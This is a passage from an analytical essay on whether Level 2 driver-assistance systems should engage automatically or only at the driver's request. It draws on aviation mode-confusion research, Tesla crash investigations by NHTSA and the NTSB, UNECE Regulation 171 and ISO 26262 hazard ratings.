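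Unlike systems that the driver must switch on, an aircraft's autopilot can change mode without the pilot touching anything, such as when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe condition. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods argued that this places new demands on attention, because the pilot has to track which mode the automation is in and what it is doing. They called this ability "mode awareness" and included in it anticipating what the automation will do next.

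Their evidence came partly from a simulator study of 20 airline pilots. The flight included events that a pilot could handle properly only by knowing which mode the automation was in. During one of these, an aborted take-off, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust. Only four responded entirely correctly, and one of those said he had just been following the standard procedure. Three pilots could describe the modes accurately afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it.

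Sarter and Woods also discuss an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a descent mode that left the engines idling and ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. One of the three ways to enter this mode was easy to miss. The mode began if the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. In their account, the pilot did this without realising the aircraft was that close to the earlier altitude, and the crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

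The pilot at Bangalore had operated the control himself, but he had not meant to select that mode. People who switch something on know what has changed only if they know what the control does. Someone who borrows a Hyundai and presses the cruise control button, not knowing that it also turns on automatic steering on the motorway, is in a milder version of the same position.

### Changes that nobody commanded

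Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked with colleagues on finding design features that can lead to mode confusion before anybody uses the system. They identified six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, a lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, defines an indirect mode change as one that the automation makes without an explicit command from the operator.

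Their method compares three models: one of what the software does, one of what the operator's manual leads people to expect, and one of the steps the operator takes. If the software changes state and no step by the operator leads to the change, the analyst has found an indirect mode change. The analyst then checks whether the operator could have known about it from the displays.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried this on a flight management system they based loosely on the MD-11 airliner's, inventing the details they lacked. During a descent, the system checks the aircraft's speed 750 feet above the altitude at which a speed limit begins. If the aircraft is going too fast, the system levels it off until its speed is three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent. The pilot sees a message about the speed limit appear and later disappear, but the panel that shows the flight mode does not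 change. As a partial remedy, they proposed alerts for "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would make the pilot more likely to notice the mode change, although the mode would still change by itself.

More recently, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), including Leveson, adapted a broader method of hazard analysis to the same problem in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. Analyses of this kind show where people could become confused, but not how often they do. Rodriguez and colleagues leave it to human factors specialists to decide whether a particular case is a real problem.

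Automatic engagement is by definition an indirect mode change, but many indirect changes also happen in cars whose systems engage only after the driver has asked. On the imaginary motorway trip in the previous section, the driver pressed the button once, and lane centring then became active twice and dropped out once by itself. Anyone who rejects automatic engagement because drivers lose track of changes they didn't make should also want the driver to press the button again after the roadworks, which Regulation 171 does not require.

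Unlike switching on, dropping out can't depend on the driver's permission, because a system that has lost the lane markings has nothing to steer by. So the change that leaves a driver with 1.4 seconds on a bend will often be indirect, no matter who has to switch the system on.

### The exit ramp

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a near miss that Degani had in an ordinary car with conventional cruise control, which is a good example of an indirect mode change. Bored and tired in slow highway traffic on a rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 mph. A few minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no light to show that it was on.

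The exit ramp ran downhill and then uphill, ending with a curve into a busy junction. Degani took his foot off the accelerator, planning to coast down and take the curve slowly. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control began driving the car again. The jolt surprised him, and he lost control as the car sped into the junction, which was luckily empty.

The table, adapted from their analysis, compares what happens when a driver going at 60 mph lifts their foot off the accelerator.

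| State of the cruise control | Position of the on/off switch | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Slows down and keeps slowing |
| On, with no speed set | On | Slows down and keeps slowing |
| On, with 40 mph stored, after the driver has cancelled it with the brake | On | Slows down and keeps slowing |
| On and set to 40 mph, with the driver holding 60 on the accelerator | On | Slows to 40 mph, then holds 40 |

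In all four states the driver controls the speed with the pedal, and in three of them the switch is in the same position. Nothing on the dashboard distinguishes the last state from the two above it. As Andre and Degani point out, even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls what lifting off the pedal would do. The driver would have to remember their earlier actions, and Andre and Degani think a well-designed machine should not depend on that.

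The incident supports part of the argument for driver initiation. The change that surprised Degani was the only automatic one in the system. If the cruise control had waited for him to press "resume", the car would have coasted up to the junction as he intended. Under Regulation 171, systems also resume by themselves after the driver has accelerated. This is usually harmless, but on the ramp Degani wanted the car to keep slowing down.

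But he had also switched the cruise control on himself, with two deliberate actions, and then overridden it himself. Ten miles at 60 mph takes ten minutes, and for those ten minutes he had his foot on the accelerator, which would have felt just like driving without cruise control. He knew the cruise control was on when he pressed the button, but he had forgotten by the time he reached the exit. We can't judge how common this is from one researcher's memory of one bad night, but it does show that drivers can lose track of a change they made themselves.

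### What 96 drivers expected

A driver can know that the system is on and still be wrong about what it can do. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, a study for the American road safety regulator, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested how much such beliefs matter. They recruited 48 men and 48 women aged 24 to 54 around Blacksburg, Virginia, and had them drive a modified 2015 Infiniti with ACC.

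The steering assistance came in two versions, a more capable one like lane centring and a less capable one like lane keeping. Before the drive, the researchers gave each person training that described either the more or the less capable version. For some people the description matched the car, while others expected too much or too little of it. When the automation was active, a green "A" appeared on a display in the centre console.

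Each person drove on public roads first and then on a closed track, where they completed 12 trials: four while texting, four while watching a video and four with no extra task. Midway through, either the steering assistance failed and the car began to leave its lane, or a slow vehicle suddenly came into view ahead.

On public roads, drivers whose training had led them to expect more of the car were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the steering they had. They also had their hands off more often just before the surprise. So people's beliefs about the car affected how they supervised it, but Russell and colleagues found no effect of training or capability on how quickly drivers responded to the surprise.

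The response times offer little reassurance. With four combinations of training and steering, and two kinds of surprise, there were on average only 12 drivers for each combination, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Having a hand off the wheel also matters more on a motorway bend than on a closed track with a safety driver in the back who has a second steering wheel.

After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. Their stated trust in the system, which was already high, did not change significantly. When the slow vehicle came into view, several drivers were looking ahead but did not brake. They told the researchers they wanted to "see what the car would do".

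Those last drivers knew ACC was on and were relying on it, so another press of a button would not have helped them. Russell and colleagues review earlier research with similar cases. In early simulator studies, when researchers made ACC fail, 40% of drivers could not intervene in time to avoid a crash. In a 2012 simulator experiment by Makoto Itoh, some drivers relied on ACC to brake harder than it could, and others expected it to stop for a stationary vehicle. He suggested that the second group had seen it slow behind moving vehicles so often that they assumed it could stop for stationary ones too.

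None of these studies made the comparison the argument needs, between drivers who had switched the system on and drivers whose car had switched it on for them. A fair test would give two groups the same car, display and road, and vary only whether the driver or the car switched on the lane centring. Some minutes later, the lane centring would cut out, or the driver would need to do something it resists, such as moving over for a cyclist. The researchers would then compare how the two groups reacted.

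Asking drivers what the car is doing would be easier but less reliable. Sarter and Woods warn that stopping a simulation to ask about the mode reminds people to think about it, which changes the awareness being measured. They prefer to plant events, such as the aborted take-off, and infer what people knew from how they respond.

### Confusion after a deliberate act

One objection to the argument is that drivers get confused about systems they switched on themselves. They may have pressed the button on a road where the system could not start, or the system may have switched itself off since. If a driver presses the button where the system can only go into standby, and then takes their hands off the wheel, pressing it has made things worse, because they would otherwise have kept steering.

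Pilots did something similar in the simulator study by Sarter and Woods. At least once, seven of the 20 entered a new target, such as a route or an altitude, and then failed to engage the mode that would have acted on it. Five of the six pilots still training on that type of cockpit did this, nine times in total, as did two of the 14 experienced pilots, once each. Some were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would understand that a new target was a request to go there.

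Experience reduced the problem a lot in this small group, so drivers who use lane centring every day may be less prone to it than someone in an unfamiliar hire car.

In a later experiment, 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight while researchers tracked their eyes. The pilots often failed to notice automatic mode changes, as one would expect from the argument. They also often failed to check that the modes they had selected by hand had come on. A selected mode usually does come on, but a pilot who doesn't check will have no warning when it fails to.

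The largest set of crashes that bears on the objection comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In April 2024 it closed EA22-002, its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, after Tesla recalled the software in December 2023. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency counted 111 crashes in which the driver's inputs had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer, 211 in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, and 145 on slippery roads. The crashes with inadvertent disengagement make up nearly a quarter of these 467.

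In these 111 crashes, the driver changed the system's state without meaning to. This fits better under "unintended side effects" in the list by Leveson's group, because it isn't strictly an indirect mode change. For example, a driver might pull on the wheel to correct the car's position and accidentally switch off the automated steering. If cruise control keeps running, the car continues at the same speed, so the driver can easily believe that nothing has changed.

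The design of the steering may have contributed. Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reports that NHTSA found Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer more than competing systems did, which discouraged them from taking part in the driving. Strong resistance could also lead to accidental disengagement, because a driver who has to pull hard to make a small correction may pull hard enough to turn the assistance off. Engaging the system with an effortless button press does not make a driver think very hard about what comes next. NHTSA's closing summary said that Autopilot's ease of engagement and the amount of control it took encouraged drivers to trust it more, while its checks on their attention were weak.

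The count doesn't show what each driver believed. Some may have known that Autosteer was off and lost control anyway, or grabbed the wheel in an emergency that had already begun. There is also no figure for how often drivers disengaged Autosteer by accident and kept steering, so the count can't be used to work out how risky an accidental disengagement is. Every car in the count needed the driver to start Autosteer, so it can't be used to judge whether cars that engaged the system by themselves would have done better or worse.

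The cockpit and driving evidence supports at most the claim that people know about a change when they meant to make it, understood what it would do, and saw that it had happened, and even then they may forget. This makes it hard to argue that drivers know what a system is doing just because they switched it on.

### Would clearer signals be enough?

Defenders of driver initiation can reply that cases like these justify clearer signals, but not letting the system switch itself on. Degani's car had no cruise control light. If it had, he might have looked at it on the way to the ramp. Andre and Degani recommended clear feedback about the mode as the minimum a designer should provide, and Regulation 171 now requires it.

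This is a good answer to the objection, but people who favour automatic engagement can use it too, because it depends mostly on the signals the car gives the driver. If a chime and a change of colour are enough to tell a driver that lane centring has dropped out, they should also be enough to tell a driver that it has started. If they aren't enough, even a driver who pressed the button can lose track of who is driving as soon as the system does anything by itself.

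Signals have weaknesses too, and a disappearing symbol is an especially poor signal. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the corresponding marks vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. A driver has to notice a similar change in much less time when a lane-centring symbol goes out or turns from green to grey.

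Sounds and vibrations are harder to miss, and Sarter and Woods suggest both for operators whose eyes are busy. But where lane markings are patchy, lane centring might start and stop every minute or so, and drivers would soon tire of a chime for each change. Russell and colleagues describe a 2007 simulator study of collision warnings by Lees and Lee, which found that alarms in harmless situations could make the system less effective. Drivers took more notice of an unnecessary alarm if they could see something on the road that might have caused it. Worn paint probably wouldn't be an obvious enough cause. It would make more sense to keep the loudest signal for when the steering stops, and to prevent the system from switching back and forth.

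A driver who changes cars also has to learn a new set of symbols. UNECE acknowledges this in its introduction to Regulation 171, which calls for a uniform standard for signals, modes and ways of overriding the system. UNECE also concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the educational material manufacturers give them.

Requiring the driver to press a button protects against inattention in a way that no signal can. If a distracted driver doesn't press it, the system stays off and they are right to believe they are steering, which is a sensible way for a safety-critical system to fail. A driver who misses the chime when a car engages by itself wrongly believes they are still steering. The button offers this protection only at engagement, and doesn't help a driver whose hands are already off the wheel when the steering drops out.

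A driver who doesn't notice that the system has engaged will often come to little harm, since they are still holding the wheel and can override it. The danger comes when the system does something the driver doesn't want, as on Degani's ramp. Over time, a driver may also stop checking whether the system is on. If the car has started steering on the same motorway every morning for a month, the driver may let go of the wheel on the morning when it doesn't. Itoh's drivers came to expect more of ACC than it could do, which suggests that this worry is reasonable, but his experiment did not test it. Drivers who press the button out of habit could make the same mistake.

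A car could also offer to switch the system on and wait for the driver to agree. Sarter and Woods considered a version of this for cockpits, in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. They thought it could help people keep track of what the automation was doing, but noted that making everyone check everything seems counterproductive when automation is supposed to reduce their work. In a car, the driver would only have to press a button once per trip and would not have to remember that the system was available. The burden would grow if the prompt reappeared after every stretch of roadworks.

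So clearer signals answer much of the objection, but they also weaken the case for having the driver press a button. Some minutes into a trip, both kinds of car depend on the driver noticing what the display and the steering wheel are doing. Requiring the press still helps at the moment of engagement and has almost no downside, so it is a sensible default. But if having the system on prevented many crashes, that advantage would not justify leaving it off. A rule about the button also can't help when the car stops steering. Tesla has tried to address accidental disengagement by having the car re-engage by itself, which gives the driver one more automatic change to notice.

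## Who can judge whether the conditions are right

Engineers design partial driving automation for particular roads, weather and light. Outside those conditions, it may steer or brake badly even though every part is working. The second argument for driver initiation is that the driver has to decide whether the conditions are right before the system starts, because the driver can see the road and the system cannot detect all of its own limits.

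This argument rests on the claims that the car often cannot detect unsuitable conditions and that drivers usually can. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second. Because the argument doesn't depend on what drivers remember or notice on a display, most of the objections to the argument about mode errors don't apply to it.

### Who decides at each level

SAE International's taxonomy includes a table of roles that covers both the driving and the decision to engage the system. At Level 2, the driver determines "whether/when engagement and disengagement of the driving automation system is appropriate". The entry for Level 1 is almost identical.

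| Level | What the person does before engagement | What the system does before engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Determines whether and when engagement is appropriate | Nothing listed |
| 3 and 4 | Determines whether to engage the system | Permits engagement only within its operational design domain |
| 5 | Determines whether to engage the system | Permits engagement in any road conditions that a driver could manage |

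The argument depends on the empty entry for Levels 1 and 2. SAE International explains that engineers design Level 3 and 4 systems to monitor their own limits and prevent use outside them, "unlike Level 1 and 2 driver support features". It adds that a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to supervise it.

The table describes how these systems work, and SAE International states that the document imposes no requirements. A company could therefore sell a Level 2 system that engages by itself without breaking any SAE rule, although the system would not match SAE's description.

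The table also leaves the decision with a person even at Level 5, where there is hardly anything left to judge about the road. There must be some other reason for this, perhaps that people should get to choose whether they drive. The argument from conditions therefore explains only part of the pattern.

### Limits the car cannot detect

UNECE also admits in the introduction to Regulation 171 that a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions, and says it expects the driver to be in control at all times. Paragraph 5.3.5.3 requires the manufacturer to identify which of the system's limits the system itself can detect, and how. For any limit the system can't detect, the manufacturer must show the approval authority why this does not affect safe operation (5.3.5.4). For many of these limits, the obvious explanation would be that the driver will notice when the system reaches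 them.

Some limits are easy for a car to detect. It can measure its own speed, check the seat belt and look up the road on a map. Poor visibility is much harder to detect, because a camera in thick fog may produce a picture with no car in it, just as it would on an empty road. To tell the two apart, the software has to work out from the picture itself whether visibility is poor.

Other facts never reach the sensors. A driver may have heard on the radio that the road ahead has flooded, or may feel too tired to supervise the system. Sometimes the driver can give the car such information. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, includes a "Bike Rack Mode" for using the system with a rack on the back, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). But a manufacturer can't provide a setting for everything a driver might know.

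### Unintended activation as a hazard

Safety engineers ask what happens if a system starts when nobody wanted it to. Under ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, they rate each hazard on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4. E4 means that drivers spend more than a tenth of their driving time in the situation, and E3 means between 1% and 10%.
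- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90% could, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

Regulation 171 also uses controllability, which UNECE defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. The regulation requires the system's actions to remain controllable even when the system fails.

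The three ratings together give an "automotive safety integrity level" (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to guard against the fault. ISO sets out the levels in a table, but when none of the ratings is zero, adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

The next table applies this to lane centring on a motorway. The ratings are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to support its own with tests.

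| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring starts by itself while the driver is holding the wheel in an ordinary lane | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8: ASIL B |
| Lane centring starts by itself in roadworks and follows the old markings towards a barrier | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9: ASIL C |
| Lane centring stops without warning on a bend while the driver's hands are off the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10: ASIL D |

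In the first row, the driver is already holding the wheel and can overpower the system. If tests showed that only 95% of drivers coped with the surprise, the rating would become C2 and the result would be ASIL C. The roadworks in the second row are less common, but the driver has less time and room to correct the steering. The unwanted stop has the worst result because nobody is steering.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, such as lane centring that starts because of a software bug. If the manufacturer designed the system to start by itself and it does so in thick fog, nothing has malfunctioned. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A high ASIL for unintended activation is therefore a good reason to prevent faults, but it doesn't show that automatic engagement is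 unacceptable.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method that Bishop and colleagues adapted to study mode confusion, doesn't assume that anything has broken. The analyst takes each command and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. The command to engage lane centring could cause trouble in several ways:

- The driver or the software gives it in a dangerous place, such as roadworks where the old markings still show.
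- It comes too early, while the car is still merging from a slip road.
- The system keeps running too long, after the motorway has turned into an ordinary road.
- Nobody gives it at all. For a comfort system this is usually harmless, because the driver is already steering.

The analyst then looks for mistaken beliefs or missing information that could lead to the unsafe command. In the roadworks, the driver can see the cones and the workers but doesn't know that the radar is slightly out of line. The software may have detected the radar fault but treat the old markings as the lane.

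STPA produces constraints, such as "lane centring must not start where temporary and permanent markings conflict", but it doesn't determine who should give the command. Designers have to decide whether the driver, the software or both should enforce each constraint. If they choose the driver, they are assuming that drivers will do this well.

### Two crashes in Florida

Much of what investigators know about how drivers use this freedom comes from crashes. On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The Tesla went under the trailer and its driver died. The highway had separate carriageways, but traffic could cross it at junctions. Tesla had designed Autosteer for highways without such crossings and told owners so, but the car let the driver use it there.

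The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, found that Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting the car driver stop paying attention for so long and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their Level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for.

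On 1 March 2019, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, also in Florida. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph on a highway with a 55 mph limit hit a trailer that was crossing the road, and again the driver died. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for roughly the last eight of those seconds. This time the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor. It also faulted NHTSA for having no method of checking that manufacturers had adequate safeguards.

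Tesla replied to the NTSB that limits of this kind do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable. This is almost exactly the second argument for driver initiation, and it agrees with SAE's table.

The driver at Williston might have forgotten that he had switched the system on much earlier, but the driver at Delray Beach deliberately switched it on ten seconds before the crash, on a road it was not designed for.

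Two crashes can't show how often drivers choose badly. Most drivers who switched Autopilot on may have done so on suitable roads, and nobody investigates the trips on which a driver sensibly left it off. But the crashes do show a gap in the argument, because judging whether conditions are right requires knowing what the system needs as well as seeing the road. Both drivers could have seen that traffic could cross the highway, but they may not have known, or may not have cared, that this made the road unsuitable for Autosteer.

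### What drivers hear about the limits

Drivers get this knowledge mostly from manufacturers, who describe their products in public statements as well as in manuals. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, lists 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about what FSD can do. In one post, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When somebody said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied in another post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

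NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement is accurate, and whether it implies that the system is more capable than it is. Because Tesla relies on drivers to choose the right conditions, it shouldn't also tell them that conditions hardly matter, whether or not Musk's statement is accurate. If it is, drivers have little left to judge about the conditions, but if it isn't, drivers who believe it will switch FSD on when they shouldn't.

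The letter also asks for Tesla's own assessment of how well its customers understand the limits. That assessment would be more useful here than a crash report, because it would show whether drivers have the knowledge this argument assumes.

### Recall 23V-838

The largest attempt to correct drivers' use of Autopilot was recall 23V-838, in December 2023. It covered about 2.03 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). NHTSA's concern was that Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out a software update that

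- made the visual alerts more prominent
- made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off
- added checks when the driver engaged it, and when the driver used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs
- suspended the use of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention.

The NTSB had wanted Autosteer confined to controlled-access highways, and the update did not do that. But it did apply extra checks on other roads, which was possible only because the car could already tell, at least roughly, what kind of road it was on. So it is hard to justify letting drivers decide where to use Autosteer by saying that the car can't tell roads apart.

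In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation that had led to the recall and opened a review of whether the update was adequate. Some cars had crashed after receiving it. Tesla had also said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Making that part optional is a strange way to deal with misuse, because the drivers who most need stricter supervision are probably the least likely to choose it.

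The update's simpler engagement is also odd. It may have reduced confusion about whether Autosteer was on, but NHTSA had criticised Autopilot partly for being easy to engage. If drivers are supposed to judge the road before they press the button, making engagement quicker doesn't obviously help.

### FSD in glare and fog

A car that decided for itself whether conditions were right would need to detect when poor visibility was impairing its sensors. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of whether FSD can do this, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million in the preliminary stage, and lists nine crashes,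 in which one person died and another was injured.

In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone. It therefore needed software to detect when the cameras were impaired and warn the driver, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

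Tesla started work on an improved version of the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The closing document for the preliminary stage, which has the same title, adds that in April 2025, by NHTSA's summary, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. If it works as described, glare, one of the hard limits, would be much less of a problem. NHTSA has asked for the tests.

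Nine crashes among more than three million cars is a small number, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how far those cars drove on FSD in poor visibility. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number may be higher. The argument about who should decide doesn't depend much on the rate, only on the fact that FSD sometimes keeps driving when its cameras are impaired and the software hasn't detected it. A version that switched itself on could miss the same impairment and start driving in those conditions.

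A more sensitive detector would catch more of these cases, but it would also raise more false alarms, perhaps on every drive into a low sun. NHTSA is interested in how Tesla has handled this trade-off. In its letter, the agency asks about a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and about Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Tesla may have had good reasons for both, since drivers tire of frequent chimes. But a silent yellow message is easier to miss when the danger is real.

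These crashes also raise doubts about relying on the driver's judgement, because each car had a driver, and people can normally see fog. NHTSA says the drivers may not have known that conditions were reducing FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in. A driver can see that it is foggy without knowing how much the cameras can still detect. Glare may be even harder to judge, because a driver who has lowered the sun visor may see the road quite well when a camera behind the windscreen can't.

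The letter, dated 2 July 2026, gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 requests, including one for the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. That list would be just as useful to drivers, who are supposed to compensate for those limitations. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Digital Trends still described the investigation as open in its report on a crash of 13 October 2026.

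In that crash, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed that it was active. If it was, neither the driver nor the system responded to the closure.

### The driver asks and the car checks

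A car can require both judgements, so that nothing happens until the driver has asked for the system and the car's own checks have passed. Regulation 171 works this way. As well as the deliberate act that switches the system on, paragraph 5.5.3.2.2 sets conditions that the car must meet before the system can become active:

- The driver is in the driver's seat with the seat belt fastened.
- The system is able to monitor whether the driver is disengaged.
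- The system has not detected any failure that affects its safe operation.
- The system has not detected that it is outside its limits.
- The other safety systems that the regulation requires, such as emergency braking, are working.

The fourth condition is met as long as the car hasn't detected that conditions are unsuitable, even if it hasn't established that they are suitable. A system that cannot recognise fog would therefore meet it in fog. The driver's request is the only other check at that point, so the regulation relies on it most when the car is least able to detect unsuitable conditions.

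Having both the driver and the car check the conditions can be safer than leaving the decision to the car alone. As an invented example, suppose that in unsuitable conditions drivers would wrongly switch the system on one time in five, and the car would wrongly accept the request one time in ten. If the mistakes are unrelated, the system starts in one of every 50 such cases, compared with one in ten if the car decides alone.

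But the mistakes may well be related. Drivers might come to assume that if the car lets them switch the system on, the conditions must be fine. They would then press the button every time without making their own judgement, and the system would wrongly start one time in ten. UNECE warns in its introduction that the better a system is, the more drivers are likely to trust it and the less they will supervise it.

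Restricting a system to mapped roads avoids this problem when the limit is the type of road, because the system won't switch on anywhere else. General Motors and Ford do this with their hands-free systems. A map that included only controlled-access highways would have excluded both of the Florida roads, whatever the drivers thought. It wouldn't have helped with glare, and it can't show roadworks that began this morning unless somebody updates it. Maps work well for conditions that stay the same for months, but the driver or the sensors have to detect those that change faster.

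Restricting a system to mapped motorways also makes it less useful, and Tesla has advertised FSD partly on the fact that it isn't limited to selected highways. Ordinary roads could be mapped too, but a map that included every road would no longer restrict where drivers could use the system.

### Checking the driver

Conditions change during a trip, so the driver has to keep judging them after the system starts. The original 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and sets the latest time for each warning. The table shows the sequence for a driver who looks away while travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and doesn't look back.

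| Time after looking away | What the system must have done by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over immediately | 390 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring the car to a stop | 540 metres |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. A glance back at the road may reset the sequence if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, but manufacturers must have a way of dealing with drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

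These times are short enough to catch a driver who is reading a message or has fallen asleep, but too long for many emergencies. In the braking example from the first section, the driver had to brake within about four and a half seconds of the car ahead starting to brake. If the driver looked away just as that car began to slow, the first request to look back could come half a second too late. A collision warning or emergency braking might act sooner, but the monitoring alone would not prevent the crash.

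Manufacturers can also adjust how strict the monitoring is, at least outside the countries that apply Regulation 171. According to the notes for version 15 of FSD, as Teslarati reproduces them, the camera can now monitor attention more often when the driver is wearing a hat or sunglasses. The notes also list, without explanation, less strict monitoring in the "higher speed driver profiles", which set how fast FSD drives. One would expect stricter monitoring at higher speeds, since the car travels farther while its driver isn't looking.

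The last safeguard is a lockout, which takes the decision away from a driver who has shown poor judgement. Paragraph 5.5.4.2.8.1 of Regulation 171 requires the car to refuse to activate the system for the rest of the trip if prolonged inattention has made the car begin an emergency stop more than once. After the first such stop, a driver who ignored every warning may still be able to switch the system on again. The lockout also ends the next time the driver starts the car. Manufacturers can be stricter, and the suspensions in Tesla's recall were also meant to discourage repeated inattention.

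Automatic engagement could keep all of these safeguards except the driver's request. The car could still start the system only on mapped roads and with a working camera on the driver, and it could lock out people who don't pay attention. How much the driver's request matters depends on how often drivers leave the system off in conditions that the car would have accepted, such as fog that the software hasn't recognised. Nobody seems to have published a figure, but manufacturers whose cars already send back driving data could estimate it by comparing how often drivers switch the system on in clear weather and in fog on the same stretches of road.

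## Responsibility and the act of switching on

The third argument for driver initiation is that a person who chooses to use a machine can fairly be held responsible for supervising it. A driver makes that choice by pressing the button. A driver whose car starts steering unasked never agreed to supervise it, so blaming them when it steers badly seems unfair.

Laws and court cases are more useful than crash figures for assessing this argument, because they show how much weight legislators, prosecutors and juries have given to the act of switching on. Crash figures can't settle it, because the argument doesn't imply that drivers who press a button will crash less.

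Part of the difficulty is that switching the system on could do three different things. It could show that the driver consents to the machine controlling the car, give the driver a duty to supervise, or transfer the driving itself, so that the driver is no longer responsible for how the car moves. A driving instructor who lets a learner take the wheel has consented and has a duty to supervise, and so can't start reading a newspaper the way a taxi passenger can.

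### At Level 2, the driver stays responsible

A driver who switches on a Level 2 system remains responsible for controlling the car, even when the system starts a manoeuvre by itself. In its introduction to Regulation 171, UNECE states that there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". UNECE accepts that a car may not always obey national traffic rules during manoeuvres that the system proposes or initiates, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. It relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate for this. If the car begins to overtake where overtaking is illegal, the driver is responsible, and may have had only about three seconds' notice.

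The driver has to steer, brake and watch the road from the moment the car sets off, and must still make sure that all of this happens after pressing the button to switch on the automation. The button press therefore doesn't create the driver's responsibility, and a legislator could leave that responsibility unchanged even if lane centring came on by itself.

The driver's job does change, however. Supervising means watching for a long time with little to do and then acting within seconds, and the Williston crash shows how badly it can go. It is reasonable to think nobody should have to do this job without being asked. I find no legal basis for that view, but it is a good moral reason for asking first.

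### At Level 3, the system takes over the driving

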